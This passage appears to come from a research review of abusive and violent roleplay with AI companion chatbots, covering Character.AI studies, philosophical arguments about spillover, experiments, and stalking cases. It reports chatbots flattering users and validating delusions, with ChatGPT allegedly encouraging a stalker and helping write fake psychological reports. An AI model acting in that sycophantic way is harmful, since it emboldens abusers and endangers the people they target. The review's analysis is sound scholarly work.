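| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or control | 18% | 9% |
| A danger or trap, such as a kidnapping | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

One description can count in several rows. A jealous mafia boss who has fallen for his assistant could appear in most of them.

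The 22% of popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues counted as violent includes some that do not abuse the user. The researchers counted physical aggression, yelling, humiliation, adjectives such as "ruthless", and jobs that suggest violence. A boyfriend who would kill to protect the user counts as violent, and so does an enemy soldier who has never met the user. They describe the language as "not overly graphic". They report that violence ran from the character to the user more often than the reverse, but don't give a percentage for either direction.

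Violence was nearly twice as common among popular characters as in the random sample, which suggests that some users want it. But popular characters were also more likely to be romantic, and many of the site's romances involve a dangerous man, so users may be choosing these stories for reasons other than the violence.

The study's discussion of age overstates its data. Kieserman and colleagues write that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly underage, but then give a figure of 20% for ages 13 to 17. In their table, the figure is 21% of the popular descriptions that state an age, and fewer than a quarter of popular descriptions state one. That is about 5% of all popular descriptions, although some of the others may imply a young character through a school setting. The researchers' main worry, which does not depend on the percentage, is that nothing stops an adult from writing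 a childlike character and giving it sexual behaviour.

### Who plays which part

Of the popular character descriptions that indicated a gender, 87% had at least one male character and 17% had at least one female character. When a romance involved unequal power, the character usually had more than the user. For example, the character might be a chief executive and the user his assistant, a pop star and the user his fan, or a prince and the user a tourist in his country.

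*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found the same pattern in a different sample. The study analysed 2.1 million English greetings, and two graduate students who did not know its purpose each rated 300 greetings. The user was less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of the ratings and more powerful in 16.8%. The user was more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. The remaining ratings showed no clear difference.

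When software grouped the greetings by theme, trouble with a boyfriend or husband was one of the most popular themes. Some of these men were supportive, others were jealous or abusive, and in some stories the user had to win the love of a cruel partner. The software's labels matched human judgement only 69% of the time, so Lee and Joseph advise using its figures to compare themes, not to say how common each one is. They also think most of the site is fairly harmless fan fiction.

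All this is close to the reverse of the 2022 news stories about Replika, in which men created girlfriends and then berated them. Both accounts may be accurate, since many of Character.AI's ready-made situations follow romance novels, anime or games, and Replika has no such catalogue. But someone who had read only the Replika stories would overlook the many people who choose a character that will be cruel to them.

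Neither study could identify these users, and a greeting that casts the user as a man's wife does not show that the user is a woman. The closest evidence comes from *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of 4,172 introductions that users had posted on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat service. Women made up 35.1% of these users, non-binary people 26.8% and men 20.4%, while the rest did not say. People who join a fan community may differ from the millions who only chat, but these figures fit the idea that many users who take the weaker role are not men.

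### What happens after the greeting

Users may not play the role that a character's description sets up for them. Alice the Bully, one of the most popular characters on Character.AI, opens by insulting the user and bumping into them. Blake and colleagues, who only read posts, found one on Discord in which a 15-year-old described discovering Alice through a YouTube video about putting her in her place. The video had more than 800,000 views. Anyone coding Alice's greeting would record a character who is aggressive towards the user, but many users may have come to bully her.

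The character may not follow the description either. Kieserman and colleagues tested this by making 90 copies of one character. When a single field gave the character's age, 39 of 40 copies stated it correctly and one declined to answer. When several fields gave different ages, no field consistently determined the answer, and copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared in none of the fields. This shows that the description reaches the model, but stating one simple fact is much easier than maintaining a personality through a long story. Users on Discord complained of villains who developed morals and relatives who turned romantic.

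Many creators also write very little about their characters. In Lee and Joseph's sample, only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a definition, the field for detailed instructions. For most characters, the greeting therefore provides much of the setup, and what follows depends on the model and the user.

Popularity figures don't show how many people roleplay violence or how often. A character's total counts messages from all users, so a few people could account for much of it. It also includes chats in which a character described as a violent husband is never violent.

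Only the conversations themselves can show who did what. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of conversations that users donated to researchers, describes one in which the user played a parent in authority and the chatbot a rebellious child, and another in which the user wanted comfort and reassurance from a romantic partner. Blake and colleagues cite an analysis of Character.AI transcripts in which up to 30% touched on "illicit and taboo" topics, but that label need not mean violence. Donated chats are also a biased sample, because people are unlikely to hand over the ones they are ashamed of.

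### Young users who wanted more violence

Blake and colleagues also analysed 148 Discord posts by users under 18, most of them written between December 2024 and March 2025. Some users said they enjoyed insulting characters to see how they would respond. Others acted out kidnappings or shootings, and several complained that the filters blocked fights no worse than those in the games they played. A 13-year-old who liked mafia bosses asked to be able to punch characters before a warning appeared. Character.AI has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

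Users in the same community also complained that, unprompted, adult characters made advances to users who were playing someone underage and characters written as siblings tried to start a romance. One user suggested that a character should ask for consent first. Kieserman and colleagues also found complaints about unwanted sexual content on Reddit, though far more people complained of getting too little. These users seem to have wanted control over the story, and the filters frustrated them by blocking scenes they had chosen and allowing some they didn't want.

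Blake and colleagues interpret much of the violence as play. They compare it to children starving their characters in The Sims, a game about running a household, and argue that such play lets young people test limits where little is at stake. One older user recalled playing out long torture scenes as a child and said they had meant nothing.

The comparison is persuasive for slapstick and battles with dragons. It is less persuasive for everything else in the posts, because the researchers had only what young people chose to tell their peers, and teenagers have reasons both to exaggerate their transgressions and to play down how serious they are. The researchers say that not all of this play is harmless. They did not report how many of the 148 posts involved violence, so the study shows that some young users wanted more violence, but not how many did.

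### Rehearsal or fiction

McGlynn and colleagues fear that such scenes normalize abuse and let users rehearse it. They expect the effect to be stronger than that of pornography because the scene is personal and the chatbot responds to whatever the user does. They add that the practice is also social. Graphika found online communities whose members shared ways to get around safeguards and admired one another's characters.

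They also argue that abusive chats could make the model more likely to write abuse for other users, because Character.AI trains its models on users' content and does not disclose any filter for sexual violence. This is possible, but the company could be filtering its training data without disclosing it.

One defense of this roleplay is that people have long explored violence and domination in fiction without wanting either in life. Kieserman and colleagues trace the kidnappers and cruel lovers on Character.AI to romance novels and fan fiction, where a captive falling in love with her captor is a familiar plot. Lee and Joseph draw the same parallel, and note that some feminist scholars defend romance as a genre that can challenge men's power as well as reinforce it. Consensual fantasy between adults is another precedent. One Reddit user described introducing characters to bondage and domination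 "in a healthy way", and another replayed situations that had once set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt and the practice helped with recovery.

So far, both sides argue mainly by analogy. Defenders compare the roleplay to romance novels and critics compare it to pornography, but neither comparison proves whether interactive text roleplay is harmful. The next section covers experiments that address the question more directly by testing whether abusing a machine changes how people treat others.

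The analogy with novels is also incomplete, because a reader cannot decide what a fictional husband does next, whereas a roleplayer can choose each blow and see the victim react. So "rehearsal" is a sensible word for playing the attacker, but it hardly fits a user who plays the wife. If her story does harm, it more likely does so by teaching her to see jealousy and control as signs of love, and a novel could have that effect too. Lee and Joseph suggest studying the mental health of women who spend time with more powerful male characters. Rehearsal and normalisation therefore need separate tests, with different users.

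What a community's members share is better evidence than the community's existence, since fan fiction has always had communities. Advice on plot is ordinary, but trading ways to get a chatbot to sexualise children is not, and comparing it to romance between adults does not excuse it.

The two sides even disagree about tags. McGlynn and colleagues argue that a "domestic abuse" tag on Chub AI shows that the site treats violence against women as a genre. Kieserman and colleagues recommend that Character.AI adopt tags and trigger warnings like those on Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site. Both have a point, because the same tag helps one person avoid a scene and another find it. A site could keep the warning without suggesting "rape" as a tag to everyone who opens the form.

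It is also easy to confuse a character's refusal with a user's. McGlynn and colleagues cite a test in which the writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on the companion app EVA AI, and the character objected but did not end the conversation. They also criticise Character.AI for treating refusal or distress during a roleplay as part of the story. A character's refusal may be part of the story, as in a novel, but a user's refusal is different because the user is a person who can be hurt. If a user steps out of the role to say stop, or seems to be a child, the chatbot should not continue the scene, whatever one thinks of violent fiction.

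### Telling the cases apart

The word "violent" can describe both a gothic romance and practice for an assault. Four other features would better distinguish them, though researchers haven't yet tested how well any of these features predicts harm.

Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion chats with characters based on real people, mainly K-pop singers, athletes and internet personalities. They excluded any name that appeared in 25 or fewer greetings, so their count could not pick up private individuals such as a user's ex-wife. On Discord, young users had made characters of friends, crushes and an English teacher. Most such characters are probably affectionate or silly, so using a real person's likeness matters little by itself. It matters much more when the scene is violent or sexual, and when the user can reach the person.

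Someone who repeatedly plays the attacker is closer to rehearsing abuse than someone who plays the victim or narrates for both. But novelists and game masters often play attackers too, and a user who plays the victim could still need help, for instance if the story closely follows what is happening at home. Blake and colleagues say intent can also differ, since the same dark character may be a game for one young person and a way for another to work through a painful experience.

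A single violent roleplay is weak evidence about the user. There is more cause for concern when a user returns to the same scene every night, makes the victim more and more like one particular woman, and loses interest in any other plot. But the Reddit user who repeatedly replayed distressing situations found it helpful. How the scenes change is therefore more informative than how often they are repeated, and only someone who can see the conversations over time could notice those changes.

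The most serious sign is a move from story to plan, which can appear even in a conversation with no violence in it. A user who asks about an actual address or a named person's working hours, or whether a character's method would work in real life, is no longer asking for the sake of the story.

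## Whether abusing a chatbot leads to harm to people

Abusing a chatbot could harm other people only indirectly, for instance by changing how the user treats a partner or a colleague. Researchers call it spillover when the way someone has treated a machine changes how they treat people.

Philosophers developed most of the arguments about whether such abuse spills over to people in debates about animals and sex robots, before AI companions had millions of users. Critics argue that abuse trains a habit of cruelty, while defenders answer that it lets anger out harmlessly. These claims imply opposite effects on users' later behavior, so evidence could decide between them. Critics also argue that abusing a chatbot expresses contempt for women or wrongs the chatbot itself, and either could be true even if no user ever treated a person worse as a result.

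### Cruelty as a habit

In his lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant discussed a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant thought that we owe duties only to rational beings, so the man fails in no duty to the dog. But he damages his own humanity, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

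1. People who regularly mistreat animals become more likely to mistreat other people.
2. People should avoid whatever makes them more likely to mistreat others.
3. Therefore people should avoid mistreating animals.

The modern version of the argument replaces the animals with robots that look and act like humans or pets. Flattery lists nearly twenty authors and teams who defend it at least in part, including Kate Darling, the best known. The argument does not require the robot to feel anything, because the robot is protected for the sake of people. It also applies to a chatbot that talks like a person.

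The first premise is a psychological claim that may be false. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004), a doctoral dissertation, makes this objection to Kant's original argument. It adds that Kant regards the analogy between animals and humans as a mistake, so he would do better to advise people to stop making it. The same advice would suit chatbot users, since someone who remembers that a companion is software may have no sympathy for it to lose. Kant also thought that animals can suffer, as we do, so a cruel owner ignores real suffering, whereas a chatbot only resembles a being that can suffer.

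The second premise is too strong. Drinking makes some people more violent, but few conclude that everybody should abstain. So it matters how much abusing a chatbot raises the risk of harm to people, and for which users.

Some Kantians think the case against cruelty doesn't need a psychological claim. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, points out that Kant's claim that cruelty to animals hardens people comes from his lectures, which survive only as students' notes. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published himself, cruelty to animals violates a duty to oneself to preserve a capacity for shared feeling that is useful to morality. On that view, cruelty is wrong even if it affects no other person. But this duty counts against cruelty only if cruelty weakens that capacity, which is also a psychological claim. It is easier to establish, because nobody would have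 to show that the user went on to hurt someone.

Flattery defends the argument against most objections but draws the awkward conclusion that anyone who accepts the argument has a reason to build fewer humanlike machines, since their likeness to humans is what makes mistreating them dangerous. For companions, that would mean asking why a company made the character so lifelike before asking how users should treat it.

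### Contempt for women

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, considers a sex robot shaped like a woman that can say no and struggle. He argues that forcing sex on it represents the rape of a woman, and that designing a robot for this purpose is wrong because it may make real rape more likely, it expresses disrespect for women, and enjoying the act shows a defect of character. In a footnote, he suggests that psychological abuse of such robots might be wrong for similar reasons. A man who berates an AI girlfriend is doing something similar.

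Sparrow argues that users don't decide what their actions mean, even when they know, as this man does, that they are insulting a program. Meaning is social, so it depends on what other members of the community would conclude if they saw or heard about the act. By this standard, even someone who desires robots *as* robots would be representing sex with a woman.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports an experiment in which 72% of participants thought a device was being mistreated when someone behaved aggressively towards it, compared with 12% when the behaviour was neutral. Participants made this judgement more often about smart speakers than about tablets. But the result doesn't show that observers also saw contempt for women, and they would have no reason to see it in much abuse, such as swearing at a chatbot that has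 broken your code. The argument is strongest for sexual and sexist abuse, which made up around half of the abuse in the ConvAbuse data.

Sparrow discusses the objection that fantasy belongs inside a "magic circle", where ordinary moral criticism does not apply. He has some sympathy with it, since art would suffer if every imagined desire counted as a real commitment. But people do condemn racist representations, and he sees no reason to exempt sexist ones.

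Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, makes a more damaging objection. He reads several critics as arguing that sex robots will symbolise bad sexual norms, that this symbolism will have bad consequences, and that society should therefore do something about the robots. Danaher accepts that many such robots would symbolise something bad, but argues that designers could change how they look and behave, and that societies can change what a practice means. He notes that among the Merina of Madagascar, husbands pay their wives after sex as a mark of respect. Because meanings can change, Danaher thinks a society should judge by the consequences whether to keep them.

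Danaher put less weight on consequences in an earlier paper, *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*. He argued that the criminal law may regulate some immoral conduct even if it harms nobody else, and that such conduct includes the simulated rape of a robot.

His later objection works better against sex robots in general than against abuse. Sex with a machine could easily come to mean something harmless. It is harder to imagine a society in which telling a girlfriend that she is worthless signals respect, although friends do insult each other with affection. So Sparrow's argument still holds for abuse that the user means to be degrading. But it shows only that the abuse is disrespectful, and a disrespectful act that nobody witnesses may do no further harm.

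The argument from character also doesn't depend on data about effects. Sparrow holds that someone who regularly enjoys representations of cruelty shows a cruel disposition, whether or not he ever acts on it. He admits this is puzzling, because he doubts that being loving towards a robot would make anyone kind. Judging a user's character this way also requires knowing what he enjoys, which is seldom clear from chat logs.

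Designers of sex robots also face a dilemma. If a robot can refuse sex, its owner can override the refusal, but a robot that always consents represents a woman who never says no. Similarly, if an AI companion protests at an insult, the user can enjoy or ignore the protest, but a companion that never protests plays a partner who puts up with anything.

### Whether a chatbot can be wronged

Some users feel guilty about the companion itself. *Flattery* gives the simplest argument for taking that feeling seriously. A sentient being, meaning one that can have pleasant or painful experiences, has moral status, so its interests count. We have reason to protect whatever has moral status, and therefore anything sentient.

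The argument applies to chatbots only if some of them are sentient, and this is its weakest premise. A companion that begs its user not to delete it has learned from human writing how people plead. It could produce the same words whether or not it felt anything, so the plea is poor evidence either way. Flattery expects the disagreement over machine sentience to last because it depends on unsolved questions about the nature of mind. Eskens, who writes about sex robots, attributes the moral difference between them and people to their different moral status.

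Other philosophers, including David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, hold that moral status depends on how beings relate and respond to one another rather than on their inner properties. This might explain why a companion seems to matter after years of daily conversation. But it is an odd basis for protecting a chatbot from abuse, because the companions that most need protection would be those whose users despise them.

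Even a sentient chatbot might not mind being insulted. Sparrow points out that a sentient robot might care nothing about sex. Forcing sex on it would then still violate its autonomy, but might not do the particular harm that rape does to a person. Similarly, whether calling a chatbot "stupid" would hurt it depends on what it wants, and perhaps on what its developers trained it to want.

A small chance that chatbots are sentient could still justify easy precautions, such as letting a chatbot leave an abusive conversation. But that chance is irrelevant to whether the user will go on to harm a person.

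### Letting anger out

People who defend abusing a machine as a harmless outlet usually argue that anger or violent desire builds up in a person, and that expressing it towards a machine uses it up, leaving less for other people. Eskens's paper *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* mentions the possibility that robots could satisfy people whose desires would be dangerous if they acted on them with a human. Danaher also considers this possibility and suggests that such robots might help in combination with psychotherapy, but he calls this view of desire contentious.

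Experiments give little support to the idea that venting reduces anger. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), by the psychologist Brad Bushman, students whom someone had angered either hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, hit it while thinking about getting fit, or did nothing. All of them could then blast the person with loud noise. Those who had thought about the person felt angriest and were the most aggressive, and those who had done nothing were the least aggressive. Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) reviewed 154 studies of ways to manage anger. Calming activities such as meditation reduced anger, while activities that raise arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, did not reduce it overall.

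Neither publication concerns chatbots, and typing is less physically arousing than punching. But the students who did worst closely resemble a man who models a companion on his ex-partner and insults it every evening. He is rehearsing his grievance with her in mind, and nothing in this research suggests that he will feel calmer afterwards. There is less reason to worry about someone who swears at an assistant over a failed task and then forgets about it.

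These experiments don't refute a more modest version of the claim, that abusing a chatbot can substitute for abusing a person. An angry man who writes to a chatbot may not write to his ex-partner that night, even if he is no less angry. Testing this would mean counting the messages that real people receive. Research on venting anger also leaves open what happens to sexual desires, which may work differently.

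### Supervisors who blamed ChatGPT

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, directly tested spillover from a recent chatbot. In July 2025, they recruited 200 workplace supervisors in the United States and randomly assigned them to four groups. All participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toymaker whose product had led to health complaints. They then asked it whether the toymaker should warn its customers if doing so might ruin the company and eliminate 200 jobs.

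After the model's first answer to each task, participants had two turns to ask for a better one. One group praised the model and encouraged it to feel proud. Another blamed it and told it to feel ashamed. A third expressed anger, and the fourth kept a neutral tone. All four groups received instructions for their approach, and the three emotional groups also got a definition and an example of their emotion.

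Participants then answered an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical product test. They had five minutes and could not use AI. To catch anyone who did, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious", and they excluded the 19 replies that contained it. Two raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored the emails from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The analysis covered 151 emails.

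| What the raters scored | Average after blame | Average after praise |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

All three differences were statistically significant, even after the researchers controlled for email length. But the emails that followed blame were mild on average, scoring near the bottom of the hostility scale.

The results of Bernays and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that people become more hostile towards others after blaming ChatGPT. For the emails, they compare only the blame and praise groups, and their text gives no average for the neutral group. If neutral participants scored about 1.2 for hostility, then blame made people more hostile, which would support the fear that abuse spills over. But the published figures also fit a neutral score of about 2.1, which would mean that blame changed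 nothing and praise made people gentler.

Raging at a chatbot, as the anger group did, is closer to abuse than telling it to be ashamed of a draft. Bernays and colleagues report no effect of anger on the emails.

The emotions were also not the participants' own. Someone who has followed instructions to write harshly for several turns may keep that tone for the next task, or may guess that the study is about tone. Since no group blamed a human, or wrote harsh sentences that nobody would answer, the experiment can't show that it mattered whom or what participants were blaming. The tasks were office work, and participants wrote the email in the same session, after a few filler questions. Bernays and colleagues call for studies of longer and repeated use. Their experiment is fair evidence that the tone of a chat can affect the next email, but the evidence is weak for a man who has insulted his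 AI girlfriend for months.

The chatbot's replies might matter more than the user's insults. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Sycophantic chatbots made people less inclined to behave considerately towards others than chatbots that politely told them they had acted unacceptably, so part of the difference may come from the criticism and not the flattery. Still, the study suggests that a companion could make a user treat women worse by agreeing with his complaints about them, even if insulting it had no effect on him.

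### The same people, or the same mood

People who abuse machines may also abuse other people for reasons other than spillover. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, chose 20 Twitter users who had sent an abusive tweet to Bina48 or Sophia, two humanlike robots with Twitter accounts, and 20 who had sent a harmless one. They collected 50 other tweets from each user, 25 from before the tweet to the robot and 25 from after it. They counted a tweet as abusive if it was sexually objectifying, racist, generally offensive or violent.

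Users who had abused a robot were abusive in an average of 15% of these other tweets, compared with 3% for the rest. The difference is large, but 40 people is a small sample and the abusive users varied widely.

Strait and colleagues suggest that these users may have hostile personalities, or may have been in a bad mood around the time they wrote to the robot. Either would explain both kinds of abuse. Spillover would produce a similar pattern, but it should also make the 25 later tweets worse than the 25 earlier ones. The researchers report only one combined rate for each group, so their published results don't test this. A single tweet to a robot would also be very little practice at abuse.

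If people abuse chatbots because they are already hostile, preventing the abuse would not protect anyone, though the abuse could be a useful warning sign. It would be a crude one, since 85% of the other tweets by people who abused the robots were not abusive.

### Female-labelled partners

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) studied how giving an AI a gender label changes the way people treat it. Their paper, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, was published in the journal *iScience* in December 2025. In the experiment, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, but someone who defects against a cooperator gets 100.

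Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In eight of them, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. A computer chose all the partners' moves at random. Participants also predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could tell whether a player defected for protection, expecting the partner to defect, or to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate.

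People cooperated about as often with AI as with humans (49% and 52%). But when they defected, the motive was exploitation in 40.6% of cases with AI and 29.5% with humans. Exploitation was most common towards AI partners labelled female, although players also cooperated with them more often than with male-labelled ones (55% and 40.3%). Players expected female partners to cooperate, and some took advantage of this. Across human and AI partners combined, players exploited about 20% of female partners and 11% of male ones.

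The experiment shows people applying their attitudes about gender to a machine, whereas spillover would run from the machine to people. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that discriminating against gendered AI could foster harmful habits, but they did not test this. The order of partners was random, so their data might show whether players who had just exploited a female-labelled bot were more likely to exploit a woman in the next round. Even so, this would show an effect only over a few minutes of a game played for points, and exploiting a partner in such a game, though selfish, is much milder than threatening or humiliating someone.

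### What games and pornography can lend

With so few direct tests, both sides turn to older research on violent games and pornography. Danaher reviewed the pornography debate in 2017 and found thousands of studies but no settled answer. Many studies linked pornography to slightly worse attitudes towards women and slightly more sexual aggression. Others found more progressive attitudes among users, and some researchers objected that aggressive men might simply watch more pornography. Nearly every researcher complained about the quality of the evidence. Sparrow said research on violence in films and games was similarly divided. He finds it plausible that linking rape with pleasure encourages rape, much as advertising sells a drink by linking it with pleasure, but he accepts that this won't persuade many readers.

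A survey of chatbot users would have the same problem separating cause from effect. Sparrow observes that if raping robots causes rape, then shooting robots for fun should presumably cause murder. A similar demand for consistency applies to chatbots, so anyone who thinks that violent games are harmless but that insulting a companion leads to harm should be able to explain the difference.

Someone who abuses a companion takes part, as a roleplayer does, instead of watching. A game player also takes part, but by pressing buttons under rules that reward violence. The companion's user writes the insults himself, often on the phone he would use to send them to a partner. This is nearly identical to sending verbal abuse to a person, so the habit might transfer more easily than a habit of shooting on a screen. However, he knows that nobody will read the message and be hurt.

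It is also unclear whether greater realism makes harm more likely. Sparrow notes that a realistic experience might encourage imitation, or might put people off by being less pleasant than a cartoonish one. Danaher thinks a robot's physical presence could have stronger effects than pornography, but he cannot say whether they would be good or bad. Because a chatbot has no body but does answer the user, neither the size of an effect found for games or pornography nor a finding of no effect can be applied to companions.

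### What a decisive study would need

Chu and colleagues, who collected the Reddit screenshots of companion chats, warn that toxic exchanges can normalise abuse in wider social life. The screenshots can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to measure how hostile companion users already are and how they treat people, then follow them for months, which none of the studies above did.

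A study of this question should compare each user's behaviour over time as well as comparing users with one another. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues analysed, users were more likely to turn hostile just after an apology, yet the models that apologised most often tended to receive less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Someone who had only compared models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what happens inside a conversation. Only comparing abusive users with polite ones could mislead in the same way.

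Following people over time is not enough to establish a cause, because a bad month at work could make someone nastier to both his companion and his wife. Randomly assigning some people to abuse a companion for half a year would deal with this, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve it. Researchers could instead take users who already insult their companions and randomly give them versions that accept the insults, object to them, or change the subject. If one version reduced the abuse and its users also began treating people better, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal link than anything available now. Some doubt would remain, because a companion's objections might directly improve how users treat people, as a friend's criticism can.

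Short experiments could answer the question that Bernays and colleagues left open. Researchers would need to report the neutral group's results and add a group that writes the same harsh words in a private document. If that group's later emails were as hostile as those from people who wrote the words to a chatbot, the chatbot would have made no difference.

Studies should measure what happens to actual people. It is easier to measure users' intentions or how they treat imaginary subordinates, but a user can be curt in an exercise and considerate at home, or the reverse. A user's partner could report on his behaviour, provided that he never learns what they said, since a violent man might punish them for it. Serious violence is also rare, so a study of it would have to be very large. If 1% of users would assault someone within a year, and abusing a companion raised this to 1.5%, a trial would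 need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verbal abuse is more common, so a smaller study could measure it.

An average could also hide opposite effects. If abusing a chatbot made a few users dangerous and kept a few others from sending threats, the average change might be close to zero. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which users to examine separately, such as those with a history of violence and those whose companion copies a real person.

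Danaher proposes treating sex robots as a social experiment from the start, with informed users, continuous monitoring and a willingness to stop. His reason is that new technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are clear. AI companions are already in wide use, so it is too late to introduce them this cautiously. But the companies can still change how their chatbots reply, and they hold the conversations that researchers would need. Court cases can't replace those records, because they include the men who hurt someone but leave out everyone who typed the same things and hurt no one.

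## Stalking and harassment cases in which a chatbot was used

Court records show how some people have used chatbots while stalking or harassing someone, but some records establish more than others. Someone who pleads guilty admits the crimes charged, but not necessarily every statement in the indictment, the grand jury's written accusations. A civil complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. The offender's conduct is often clearer than the chatbot's role, for which the evidence may be the offender's own account.

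### Brett Dadig

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from a suburb of Pittsburgh, considered himself an influencer and often talked about finding a wife. According to Court Watch, a site that reports on court filings, several Pittsburgh gyms banned him in the summer of 2024 for harassing women. He moved on to other gyms and eventually to other states.

Prosecutors charged Dadig in early November 2025, and a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts that December, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025). He pleaded guilty to 11 counts on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors told the court that between May and November 2025 he harassed 11 women from five states, several of whom worked at gyms, according to the office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). They said he turned up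 uninvited at the women's homes and workplaces, posted their pictures and locations online, made comments about breaking their jaws and fingers, and violated protection orders that two of them had against him.

In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). Federal guidelines recommended 41 to 51 months.

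Dadig told his podcast audience that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and "best friend". He said its replies described the "haters" his podcast attracted as proof of his relevance, and advised him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. When he asked about his future wife, it suggested he might meet her at a gym. Prosecutors wrote that he took the replies as encouragement to keep harassing women, according to TribLive, a Pittsburgh news outlet.

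Much of this is advice that a magazine might give any lonely man. It was terrible advice for a man whom gyms had banned for harassing women, but whether ChatGPT should have answered differently depends on what he had told it, which only the full conversations could show.

In *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*, the local reporter Ward presents ChatGPT's encouragement as Dadig's own claim. The headline makes it sound like an excuse, but Dadig was talking to his podcast audience, not in court, and was more likely boasting. That is also a reason to treat his account with caution, because someone who boasts about a chatbot's support will repeat the flattering replies and leave out any that told him to stop.

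The guilty plea does not show whether the chatbot contributed to the stalking, because Dadig could have committed every one of these crimes without it. When prosecutors announced the plea, they mentioned the chatbot's advice in one sentence, as something the indictment had described. Dadig's lawyer offered another explanation. He said that Dadig has bipolar disorder, was severely depressed for much of 2024, and became manic in 2025, when he travelled compulsively and had grandiose ideas. Mania could explain both the stalking and his eagerness to hear that he was destined for fame. It explains the gym bans less well, because they came in 2024, when his lawyer says he was mostly depressed.

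### James Florence

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, began harassing women online in about 2008 and much later used a chatbot to do it. From 2017 he stalked one of the women, a university professor and former friend. According to The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025), he stole underwear from her home, published faked sexual images of her and set up accounts in her name.

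Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he also made at least three chatbots in her likeness on the platforms CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports, based on an investigator's sworn statement, that he gave them details including her home address, her job, her husband's name and employer, and the date of her mother's death. If a user asked where she lived, one of the chatbots could give the real address and invite the user over.

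Strangers pulled into her driveway and parked outside the house. She and her husband installed cameras and hung sleigh bells on the door handles so they would hear anyone coming in. She also began to carry pepper spray and knives.

Police arrested Florence in September 2024. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. That July, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervision (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025). The sentence covers his treatment of several victims and the child abuse material, so it does not show how seriously the court took his use of chatbots.

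The chatbots' role is better established in Florence's case than in Dadig's, because Florence admitted giving them the professor's details and instructing them to impersonate her. The Guardian reported that he was believed to be the first stalker indicted for using a chatbot in this way. An earlier section described a public chatbot copy of a real woman as a hypothetical case. Florence created one of the professor and included her address in the character description.

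Florence had impersonated women for years through ordinary fake accounts, which need someone to write their messages. The chatbots could answer strangers at any hour without him, and the personal details made them more convincing. It is unclear how many of the visitors came because of the chatbots. He had also published the professor's address on a website alongside faked pictures of her, and some of the visitors may have found it there.

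CrushOn.ai's rules prohibited images of real people, including people whom a user knew personally. The rule evidently did not stop him.

Stalkers can use faked images without using a chatbot. In September 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Unless Strahler also used a chatbot, his case falls outside chatbot-enabled abuse as defined here. Florence's case shows how readily an abuser combines faked images with a chatbot.

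### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the name Jane Doe. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her. Her account below comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, and no court has yet tested it.

The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, for months. He came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. After Doe ended the relationship, he asked the chatbot to analyse the break-up. In July 2025 she urged him to see a mental health professional, and he replied that ChatGPT rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

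He used the chatbot to write dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Some cited a clinical referencing style that does not exist. He sent material like this to her family, friends, managers and business contacts.

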